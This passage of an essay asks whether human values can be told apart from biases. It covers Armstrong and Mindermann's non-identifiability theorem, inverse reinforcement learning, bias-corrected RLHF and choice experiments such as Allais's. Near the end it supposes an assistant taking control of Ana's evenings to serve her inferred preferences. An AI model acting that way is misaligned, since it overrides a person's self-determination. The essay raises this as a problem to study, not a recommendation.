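- We can end the algorithm at the decision, so that anything that goes wrong between deciding and steering falls outside it.

Ending the algorithm at the decision is the most attractive option. It works when the brain reaches a decision and then fails to act on it, as it would if Ana decided to phone but fell asleep with the phone in her hand. It doesn't help when tiredness affects the deciding itself. If her brain at nine never gets as far as "I'll call", an exact mapping can't include the decision she should have reached, and her algorithm will include whatever effect tiredness has on her deciding.

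### Bias and taste

Ku doesn't expect the mapping to remove errors, because the proposal has another stage. The proposal aims to find the brain's rational utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes that the brain's algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions, by the person's own higher-order criteria, "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". Ku first tried to extract those criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The revised method simulates all the ways the person might continue and combines the values they end up with. It gives more weight to continuations that best satisfy the criteria, are likelier, and remain recognizably the same agent.

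So T might be part of Ana's algorithm at first and drop out later, if it fails her own standards for deciding. Those standards are the right place to look for the difference between K and T. They also give us a way to remove the systematic errors that compression had moved into the rule.

A commenter on the outline asks how Ku tells a distortion from a value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste", and adds that much of what makes a person unique lies in such distortions. If we corrected everyone toward one standard of rationality, they might all end up alike.

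Ku answers that distortions are changes in value that come from anything other than satisfying the person's higher-order criteria, such as noise, biases or mere associations. They are not a list of everything irrational. Any simulation has to put the person in circumstances that bring their own influences, and the rule against distortions is meant to correct for those. Ku doesn't believe in norms that bind all agents and expects people's criteria to overlap without being identical. Even two people with the same criterion could still differ if it takes their current state into account.

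The reply handles present tastes better than the commenter allows. Suppose Ana loves a mediocre song because it was playing when she met her husband. Her love of the song began as an association, but it is already among her values when the simulation starts, so it stays unless her own standards reject it. Future changes are harder for the reply to handle. A man who moves in with a woman and her young son may feel little for the boy in the first week and love him after three years of shared breakfasts. Familiarity caused the change, perhaps without his applying any criterion for deciding what to value. If Ku's method examined him in the first week, it would seem to count this change as a distortion and give less weight to the continuations in which it happens. Yet many people would say that he came to see something he had missed.

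The method also depends on what the criteria are. Ku suspects, unofficially, that in humans they amount to reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. If Ana's criteria change between noon and nine, her endorsements run into the same regress. If she learned in childhood that rest is laziness, even a careful simulation could simply reproduce what her parents said.

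### When charity tidies too much

Assuming that people are coherent and instrumentally rational is a form of charity, and we need some charity to rule out the interpretation on which Ana enjoys her friend's hidden misery. But if we favor interpretations on which people are reasonable, we will sometimes judge a person to be more reasonable than they are.

Suppose a widow has paid for her late husband's phone line for six years. Every few months she calls it, listens to his recorded greeting and hangs up. An interpreter who looks for efficient means to sensible ends might conclude that she forgot to cancel the contract, or that she half believes he will answer. Each explanation makes her desires ordinary and attributes her odd behavior to an error. An extractor that accepted one of them might cancel the line to help her. But she may value hearing his voice on that line rather than on a copy,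 and be unable to give any further reason.

Charity can also remove a real conflict from our description of a person. A doctor may want to keep working in a war zone and also want to be at home while her children are small, without ever having ranked the two. A coherent utility function must rank them. An algorithm that did so would be simpler and more rational than she is, but it would attribute to her a settled preference on a question that still troubles her.

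With Ana, charity favors different rules depending on which part of her conduct we want to make reasonable. T makes better sense of her evenings, since it allows her to stay on the sofa, while K makes better sense of her apologies, since under K she has something to apologize for. More generally, if we assume that people choose good means to their ends, we end up treating their lapses as preferences. We would then interpret a smoker who regrets each cigarette as someone who wants to smoke and, for some unexplained reason, also wants to complain about it.

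Ku's requirement of ambition rules out an algorithm that covers only Ana's rested hours. Such an algorithm could be highly coherent, but it would explain less of her brain. Covering her evenings too brings the lapses back in, which makes the algorithm either less rational or more complicated. Which algorithm is right depends on how much coherence we would give up for how much coverage, and we cannot learn that from Ana's brain.

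Lewis's kind of charity at least allows for error, because it depends on what would be reasonable for someone who had lived the person's life. But the interpreter has to judge what is reasonable, and one who cannot imagine a sane person caring so much about a phone greeting will assume the widow has made a mistake.

### Mistakes worth making

We can interpret people charitably by asking what a sensible person would do with a limited brain. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) call this resource-rational analysis. They first describe the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, then the procedures available to it and how much time and effort each takes. They work out which procedure best balances good results against time and effort, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions where the two differ.

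Anchoring shows how this changes the way we see a bias. People estimating a date or a price often start from a number that comes easily to mind and stop adjusting it too soon, so their answer stays too close to that number. Suppose the first guess is 16 years off, each step of further thought halves the error, and taking a step is as bad as being wrong by 1.5 years.

| Steps of thought | Error left (years) | Cost of thinking | Total |
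|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The best choice is to stop after three steps and accept an error of two years. If a prize makes each year of error matter twice as much, a fourth step becomes worthwhile. If time pressure makes each step twice as burdensome, it is better to stop after two. So the model implies that people should be more biased when hurried and less biased when accuracy matters more, which an experimenter can test.

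This is useful for extracting values because a systematic error still counts as an error. The person in the example gives a date two years off, but they want the right date without spending long on it. A method that looked only for the shortest rule would have to attribute to them a preference for dates near the starting point. The analysis also gives an account of how limited memory and attention affect the way people use the rules they have, which Chomsky left to a separate theory.

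It suggests a way of testing Ana, too. If she has K and everything takes more effort when she is tired, then when tired she should miss calls that matter little and make the ones that matter a lot. Suppose a friend is waiting for news from the hospital and Ana phones at nine, exhausted. This fits K with a strong effect of effort better than it fits T, which would have let her sleep. A defender of T could add that the exception covers only small promises, as Ana may well have told her friends. The extractor would then have to look at promises of middling importance. The effect of effort would make her gradually less reliable as promises matter less, while an exemption for small promises might produce a sharper break.

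If an analyst may assume that dialing a number at nine is as unpleasant as Ana's behavior requires, then anything she does will count as the best use of her resources, and she can never make a mistake. Independent measurements, such as how much tiredness slows her at unrelated tasks, would limit what the analyst can assume. Even then, someone has to decide whether her dislike of effort is an obstacle to what she values or part of what she values.

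Some failures also have little to do with limited computation. A smoker who wants to quit doesn't need more time to think, because he has thought about it for years and concludes every time that he should quit, yet he keeps smoking.

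## Can observed behavior, or a view inside the brain, separate values from biases?

A smoker who has wanted to quit for years keeps smoking and complains about it. To infer his values, an observer has to decide how much of this behavior comes from what he wants and how much from how he acts on those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone cannot settle this, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

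### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. The reward *R* represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The policy *π* lists what the person does in every situation. The planner *p* turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense, habits and biases. A planner–reward pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

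They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real observer knows this much. The assumption removes Kripke's finitude problem, because the observer has no behavior left to guess, but the error problem remains.

Their first theorem is that any reward *R* fits any policy *π*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns *π*. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof works for every *R*, so all of Ana's conduct is compatible with her wanting to keep her promises, to break them, or to count blades of grass.

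Researchers already knew that behavior does not determine a unique reward. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best action the same, so this ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities shrink when we observe someone in more environments. The one Armstrong and Mindermann describe does not, because whatever the reward, some planner can account for any behavior in any environment.

It could also be harmful. Suppose an assistant must choose between two actions for Ana without knowing her reward. Since rewards run from −1 to 1, the wrong action could leave her 2 worse off than the right one. If the assistant tosses a coin, she could still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward on which it loses at least half the worst possible loss.

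### Five explanations of Ana

Suppose Ana has promised to call a friend. She calls if she is rested and stays on the sofa if she is tired. Each row of this table gives a reward and a planner that together produce exactly this behavior.

| Explanation | Reward when rested (call / sofa) | Reward when tired (call / sofa) | How Ana chooses | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K with lapses | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Best action if rested, sofa if tired | Always calling |
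| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Same conduct whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always the best action | Calling if rested, sofa if tired |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always the worst action | Sofa if rested, calling if tired |
| K reversed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Worst action if rested, sofa if tired | Never calling |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the planner alone determines what Ana does, and the reward is zero everywhere. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake and her rule is T (keep promises unless tired).

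The anti-greedy pair reverses both halves of the greedy pair. For any planner *p*, −*p* is the planner that treats each reward as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The two minus signs in −*p*(−*R*) therefore cancel, giving −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. We can reverse any pair that fits in the same way, including K with lapses. On the reversed version of K, Ana wants to break her promises, fails whenever she is rested, and succeeds only when she is exhausted.

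### Why simplicity does not help

Simplicity gave us a reason to prefer plus to quus, so we might hope it also favors K with lapses over the stranger rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward.

Whatever the shortest pair that fits Ana is, running its planner on its reward gives her policy, and the instruction to do this is short. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent pair ("ignore the reward and follow this policy") or the greedy pair ("give 1 to whatever this policy does, and take the best action"). Adding two minus signs to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair. If the shortest pair takes 10,000 bits and these instructions take at most 100, none of these degenerate pairs takes more than 10,100 bits. Similarly, K reversed is longer than K with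 lapses by only two minus signs.

The proof assumes that the programming language can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name, but they would have to know in advance which pair was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about when people are being irrational, is much longer than the degenerate ones. They have no formal definition of a sensible pair, and think that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

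They argue mainly that these judgments contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after experimenters argued with them. Because judgments of irrationality vary in this way, a sensible pair for Ana would include information about the person judging her.

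This is plausible but not conclusive. We could describe the planets' movements with laws and starting positions, or with a complete list of positions and no laws. The shortest program for producing the list would probably use the laws anyway, so leaving them out of the description wouldn't make it shorter. Likewise, if the shortest way to generate everything Ana does is to run a planner on what she values, the sensible pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones.

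A commenter on *Learning human preferences*, a 2020 post by Armstrong, makes a similar point about a hockey game. The teams switch ends after the first period, which is easy to describe if we separate what a team wants from how it plays. Armstrong replies that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't isolate preferences, but agrees that the question deserves empirical work. Even if the commenter is right about people, simplicity would only produce a tie, and K reversed would still be a candidate.

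Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we also count running time, the indifferent pair remains simple because its planner never uses the reward. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we can meet the requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others, and adjusting the proportion.

As in the quus problem, Ana's behavior does not determine which standard to use in judging some of it a mistake. But quus as first defined fits only the sums she has already done, while all five rows of the table fit everything she would ever do. Preferring short rules excludes quus but not the degenerate pairs, and if the conjecture is true, this preference favors those pairs over the sensible one.

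### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an extractor needs normative assumptions about what someone values or what counts as an error, which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Ku's requirement that an algorithm choose good means to its ends is one such assumption. It would exclude the anti-greedy pair and K reversed, but not the greedy pair, which meets it perfectly.

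People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A child can observe a parent saying "you're only saying that because you're tired", but still has to assume that such remarks identify mistakes and are not just more parental behavior to predict.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that standard methods rely on an unacknowledged assumption of this kind, that people choose approximately well. It calls this "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". Some newer systems are designed to be uncertain about which utility function a person has and to learn more by interacting with them. *The Specification Trap* argues that these systems still assume the person has one, which may be false of the doctor torn between her work in a war zone and her children.

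### Two programs, one choice

The theorem considers only behavior. But two people who behave identically could have different processes in their brains, so looking inside might help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, also called Alice. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

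Alice stays in the hand. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, as in K and K reversed.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and stays in if that chance is above one half. The other uses Bob's behavior to estimate it and stays in if the chance is below one half. Anyone who can read the program Alice is running can tell what she wants.

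But this works only if the programs' labels for the cards, Bob's behavior and the chance of winning mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such labels. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret what people do.

### What a perfect scan would show

*Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access to a person or machine. With black-box access, we can find out what it would do in any situation. With white-box access, we can also follow the internal steps behind each response. With structured white-box access, we also know what the parts mean, such as which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

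Many internal mechanisms could produce the same behavior, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them. For example, simplicity would rule out a theory in which angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts.

Simplicity is a poor guide to labeling the parts of a brain. Suppose the parts labeled "beliefs" and "preferences" both receive observations and both send signals to the part labeled "action selector". Swapping the first two labels leaves the structure of the diagram unchanged. We could also treat beliefs and preferences as wires that only pass information on, and count everything else as the action selector. This labeling is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible labeling because we don't have to specify the boundaries between the parts.

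Suppose a perfect scan of Ana's brain shows two circuits. One becomes active when she makes a promise and pushes her toward keeping it. The other becomes active when she is exhausted and blocks the first circuit's output. If we label the first circuit "values" and the second "interference", her rule is K. If we label both circuits "values", her rule is T. The wiring is the same either way. If we looked for the mechanism behind her rule, as Cain proposes, we would find the exception for tiredness, but we still wouldn't know whether it belongs to the rule.

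The scan can still count against some explanations. If the promise circuit never became active on tired evenings, it would be harder to claim that Ana wanted to call and failed. But the scan would not settle what to label a value and what to label a bias.

In a comment on another of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the human brain would help without a function that takes the model and returns a person's beliefs, preferences and biases. There may also be no part of the brain to label "preferences". One commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggests that preferences might be something onlookers infer from many parts together. Armstrong agrees that "preferences" is a way people try to interpret a robot, and one another.

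Armstrong proposes adding assumptions until few labelings remain. One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so new information should affect the part labeled "preferences" less. Others are specific to people, such as that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises, or that red faces and shouting indicate anger. Another Armstrong post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that even simple assumptions can pick out a reasonable reward. Armstrong hopes a few assumptions will let a program sort a brain into plausible parts, but allows that preferences, beliefs and biases may be so entangled that even many examples would fail.

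The assumption about slow change doesn't settle Ana's case, because both of her circuits may have gone unchanged for years. We would need an assumption about tiredness itself, or about whose judgment of tiredness counts.

### Learning biases along with values

Researchers have built such assumptions into programs and tested whether the programs recover people's values. Evans and colleagues gave theirs a fixed set of possible explanations, including false beliefs, temptation and random noise. In their examples, Alice gives in to the donuts, while Beth expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to the vegetarian cafe. The program can infer from Beth's detour that she is avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop on her route is closed, the program also allows for the possibility that she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

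Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. When 120 participants knew that the agent usually went to the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a route like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of one like Beth's. In the harder case, with donuts on two outings out of three, 54 percent of 50 participants thought the agent preferred the cafe, close to the program's 0.59. With so few participants, 54 percent is hard to distinguish from an even split. Because the test uses human judgment as the standard, it checks whether the program's normative assumptions match people's, not whether those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

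A fixed list of biases can also leave out the right one. Suppose a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long work will take, but a program whose list contains only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) remarks that we would not want an AI system to delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

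Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but a person who consistently tries to do badly also fits that assumption. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's reward in some tasks.

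They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids, some of them impatient, overconfident or overcautious. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. On average, assuming that agents choose perfectly earned 67 percent, and assuming that they choose noisily earned 80 percent. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards earned 90 percent, and starting from a near-optimal planner and adjusting it earned about 86 percent. The neural network was only an approximate planner, which lowered the scores. For an agent with no bias, an exact planner reached 98 percent, while the learned planners reached about 87 percent.

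When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point, the program that learned the planner and the rewards together became the best at predicting what an agent would do. For an unbiased agent in new grids, it predicted 72 percent of the moves correctly, compared with 64 percent with the starting point. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect that a program could predict an agent very well and still infer its rewards this badly.

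### When the model of error is wrong

The most common model of human error assumes that people choose better actions more often. An action with value *R* has probability proportional to exp(*βR*), where *β* measures how consistently the person chooses. If calling is worth 1 and staying on the sofa 0, someone with *β* = 1 calls about 73 percent of the time, and someone with *β* = 3 about 95 percent. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes earlier proofs that the model reliably identifies the best action only if people take it more often than any other. If Ana's rule is K, she does not meet this condition on tired evenings, and the model will infer T.

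Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard methods tolerate. Even a slightly wrong assumption about how strongly someone discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that the usual ambiguity about the reward is harmless if we use the inferred reward in the environment where we learned it, but not necessarily in a new one.

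*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for small errors. The person may be slightly mistaken about the goal, or choose more randomly than the method assumes, as long as a nearby reward explains the conduct. A wrong assumption about randomness has the same effect as rescaling the reward, because only the product *βR* affects choices in the formula above. A person who is half as consistent therefore looks exactly like one who cares half as much. Ana's conduct on tired evenings is the opposite of what K requires, so it is not a small error.

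Abdel Sadek and colleagues study errors that fade as a person learns. If we assume only that the learner's average loss shrinks toward zero, an observer can find the best action by copying the learner's latest choice. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the others. If the learner also follows the exponential rule, with estimates that approach the true rewards, the observer can recover the rewards too. Neither result helps with an error like Ana's, which persists for years.

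*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) argues, however, that a person's errors can help reveal their values if the errors are modeled correctly. A perfectly consistent person chooses the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices don't show how much they care. If Ana misses calls about library books when she is tired but not calls about the hospital, her lapses show that her promises about the hospital matter more to her.

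### Correcting errors that someone has labeled

Developers often train chatbots on human feedback. People choose between two answers, and a program learns from their choices how to score answers. The usual method applies the exponential rule with a single *β*, so it treats errors as noise that is equally strong in every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower *β* for a comparison when a language model judges that the person's choice probably reflects a known bias.

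One such bias appears in a problem about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Horter and colleagues trained models on data in which the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed *β* answered about 2 percent of test questions correctly, while those trained with the adjusted *β* answered 67.6 percent correctly. Before any of this training, the figure was 42.4 percent.

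Success depended on how well the judge recognized each bias. The gain was over 80 percentage points where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but at most 1 point where it was right less than 55 percent of the time. The questions had known correct answers, and the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge. These labels are normative assumptions, and good ones for questions about probability.

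Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it is paternalistic to let a language model overrule what people say they prefer, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defense is fair in Linda's case, but no experiment has established that missing a call when tired is irrational. Horter and colleagues also assume that people have true preferences that biases conceal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) questions this, suggesting that the way researchers ask about preferences may shape the answers.

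Even correct labels would leave a problem. Suppose an assistant has established that Ana's rule is K and that tiredness interferes with it. If its only aim is to maximize the reward in the first row of the table, it should not leave the decision to her on tired evenings. It could, for example, turn off the television and dial the number itself. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this, writing that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human", and add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. Ana may well want both to keep her promises and to run her own evenings, but the table leaves out the second wish.

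## Can experiments tell a mistake from a preference?

Someone who only watches Ana needs a normative assumption to tell her mistakes from her preferences. Psychologists and economists can also show people their own choices and ask whether they stand by them. If a person calls a choice a mistake and changes it, the judgment seems to come from that person, not the observer. Most of these experiments use gambles, because theories of rational choice have exact requirements for gambles and people often violate them.

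### Can a whole competence be faulty?

By the late 1970s, psychologists had found many problems on which most people give answers that break the rules of logic or probability. The philosopher L. J. Cohen argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) that such findings could never show that people's reasoning competence is faulty. In his view, the rules of good reasoning get their authority only from our intuitions about which inferences are good, which we organize into a system. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence starts from the same intuitions, much as a linguist starts from speakers' judgments about sentences. People's competence therefore cannot violate the rules, and an answer that seems wrong must be due to something else, such as inattention or an experimenter who applied the wrong rule.

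The philosopher Stephen Stich rejected Cohen's conclusion, but in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991) he accepted that it is hard to show that people are reasoning badly. They may understand a question differently from the experimenter or bring in extra premises. In the Linda problem, for example, people may take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not active in the feminist movement, and then they make no error in thinking Linda is more likely to be a teller who is active in it. Stich also agreed that we often can't tell whether an answer comes from a person's competence or from other influences on performance.

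Edward Stein examined Cohen's argument in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994). In the argument's most sophisticated version, reflective equilibrium determines both the norms of reasoning and people's competence. In *Without Good Reason* (1996), Stein concluded that we can't settle whether people are rational by analyzing concepts, and that we need the full resources of an advanced cognitive science.

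Stein seems right about reasoning. A gambler who has seen five reds in a row may feel that black is due, and feel it more strongly the longer he thinks. His considered intuitions then support a rule that the roulette wheel's results show to be bad. His competence is faulty in the same way as that of the child who never learned to borrow. But Cohen's argument is harder to dismiss when it concerns values, because there is no independent test like the wheel. If what Ana values is whatever her considered judgments add up to, those judgments cannot all be wrong about it. An experimenter can still ask whether a particular choice agrees with them.

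### Savage corrects himself

The economist Maurice Allais invented the best-known case in which thoughtful people break a rule of rational choice. Imagine a lottery in which someone draws one of 100 tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
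| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and D, which offers a much bigger prize than C with a slightly smaller chance of winning. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so the sure-thing principle requires us to ignore them. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so under this principle anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

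Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, also rules out choosing both A and D. Write *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) for the values of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Choosing A over B requires 0.11*u*(1) to be greater than 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), while choosing D over C requires it to be smaller.

The statistician Leonard Savage broke the principle when he first met Allais's problem, even though it was part of his own theory. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine what he did next. He reconsidered the problem, decided that he had made an error, and switched from D to C. He wrote that preferences cannot be in error in one sense, because they are entirely subjective, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

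A defender of A and D can reply that Savage's first choices were better. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has given up a certain million and will regret it for life, while after choosing D they have only lost a lottery that most people lose. On this view, "nothing" is a worse outcome under B than under D, so the identical entries in the table are misleading.

Even if Savage was right that A and D conflict, the principle doesn't determine which to give up. He kept A and switched from D to C, but he could have satisfied the principle equally well by keeping D and switching from A to B.

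### Arguing with the participants

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would correct themselves as Savage had. Participants chose between gambles like Allais's, read an argument for the choices they had not made, and then chose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the sure-thing principle.

Their sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real money, and got the same result. This supports the view that people who choose A and D are expressing a preference, and that their competence gives weight to certainty. The inference assumes that people who had made a mistake would recognize it after reading a short argument, which is doubtful, since people misread arguments and like to defend their choices.

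*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes another experiment from the same 1974 study, in which participants read arguments for both sides before choosing and rated how compelling each argument was. They gave higher ratings to the argument against the principle, yet most of them followed the principle in Allais's problem. If a mistake is a choice that goes against the reasons a person finds most convincing, some of these participants made a mistake by choosing as Savage recommended.

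Misunderstanding doesn't seem to fully explain the Allais pattern. Benjamin and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment that taught people the independence axiom (a close relative of the sure-thing principle) and two rules that conflict with it, one based on Allais's own argument. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have predicted.

### Choosing the rules first

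If an experimenter argues for a rule, people may accept it just to please the experimenter. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) therefore asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict between those rules and their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice after fully understanding both.

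The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. The experimenters drew each rule as a diagram, with colored circles standing for lotteries. One rule, transitivity, chooses A over C for you if you choose A over B and B over C. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, and either decision could affect how much they earned. The experimenters mixed six standard rules with the opposite of each. The opposite of transitivity, for example, chooses C over A.

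About 85 percent of participants wanted each standard rule and about 10 percent wanted its opposite, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

Participants then made 33 lottery decisions that the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. For example, a person might choose a 20 percent chance of $10 over a 40 percent chance of $6 when a 20 percent chance of $7 is also available, then switch to the 40 percent chance of $6 when the $7 option is removed. This breaks a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, because nobody would want the $7 option when the $10 one is there, so removing it shouldn't change the choice. People who had asked for a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had not asked for it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

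Finally, each participant saw the rules they had chosen next to the choices that broke them. For each conflict, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that people handled in each way. In the few remaining cases, they did something else, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
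|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Ignore a part that two lotteries share | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance (take the lottery with better chances at every prize level) | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
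| All the opposite rules | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations of a rule as mistakes. In Chomsky's terms, these people's competence includes the rule and their performance falls short of it. The conclusion assumes that revised choices reflect people's preferences better than the original ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this by arguing that people have strictly more information when they revise than when they first chose, because they can see the rule and their choices together.

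The evidence is strong for transitivity and the two rules above it in the table. For dominance, people changed their choices in only 29 percent of conflicts, even though it was the most popular rule and it is hard to imagine why anyone would want a lottery with worse chances at every level of prize. When they didn't change a choice, they were probably tired or did not see why it broke the rule, so a choice that survives reconsideration may still be a mistake. Fatigue seems to have played some part, because in a version where refusing a rule cost $1, participants left 33 percent of their first conflicts alone and 65 percent of their last.

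For independence, the rule at stake in Allais's problem, the evidence is weaker still. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 percent of the time and dropped the rule 24 percent of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31 and 22 percent. At least in this less attentive group, revising choices to fit a rule doesn't show that people accept it, because they did the same for a rule that makes no sense.

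Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. Perhaps people who find gambles confusing are glad to have a rule to follow, in which case some of their revisions reflect relief rather than a commitment they already had.

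Benjamin and colleagues add that a rule can be misleadingly appealing when shown alone on a screen, because its simplicity is obvious and the reasons for breaking it, such as regret, are not. Participants also saw the opposite rules, but these were absurd, so they gave no good reason to doubt the sensible ones.

### The same choice in two forms

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and presented the same investments in seven forms, without ever stating a rule. For example, one form might show a 50 percent chance of reaching a second gamble with a 50 percent chance of a prize, while another shows a single 25 percent chance of the same prize. When a student's choices differed between two forms, the screen displayed both and asked whether the situations differed enough for different choices to make sense. The student could then keep both choices,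 change either one or swap them.

About half of the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent, which tested whether people change their answers merely because someone asks. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, they changed their answers to 1.9 percent of the consistent pairs and resolved 46 percent of the inconsistent ones. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistent pairs fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

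Benjamin and colleagues infer that most violations of expected utility theory in their data were mistakes. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation and without error, and they acknowledge that they have not tested this. One could test it by checking whether people's later real-life choices agree with their reconsidered ones. They also regret telling students in the instructions that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, because "but" suggests that something is wrong.

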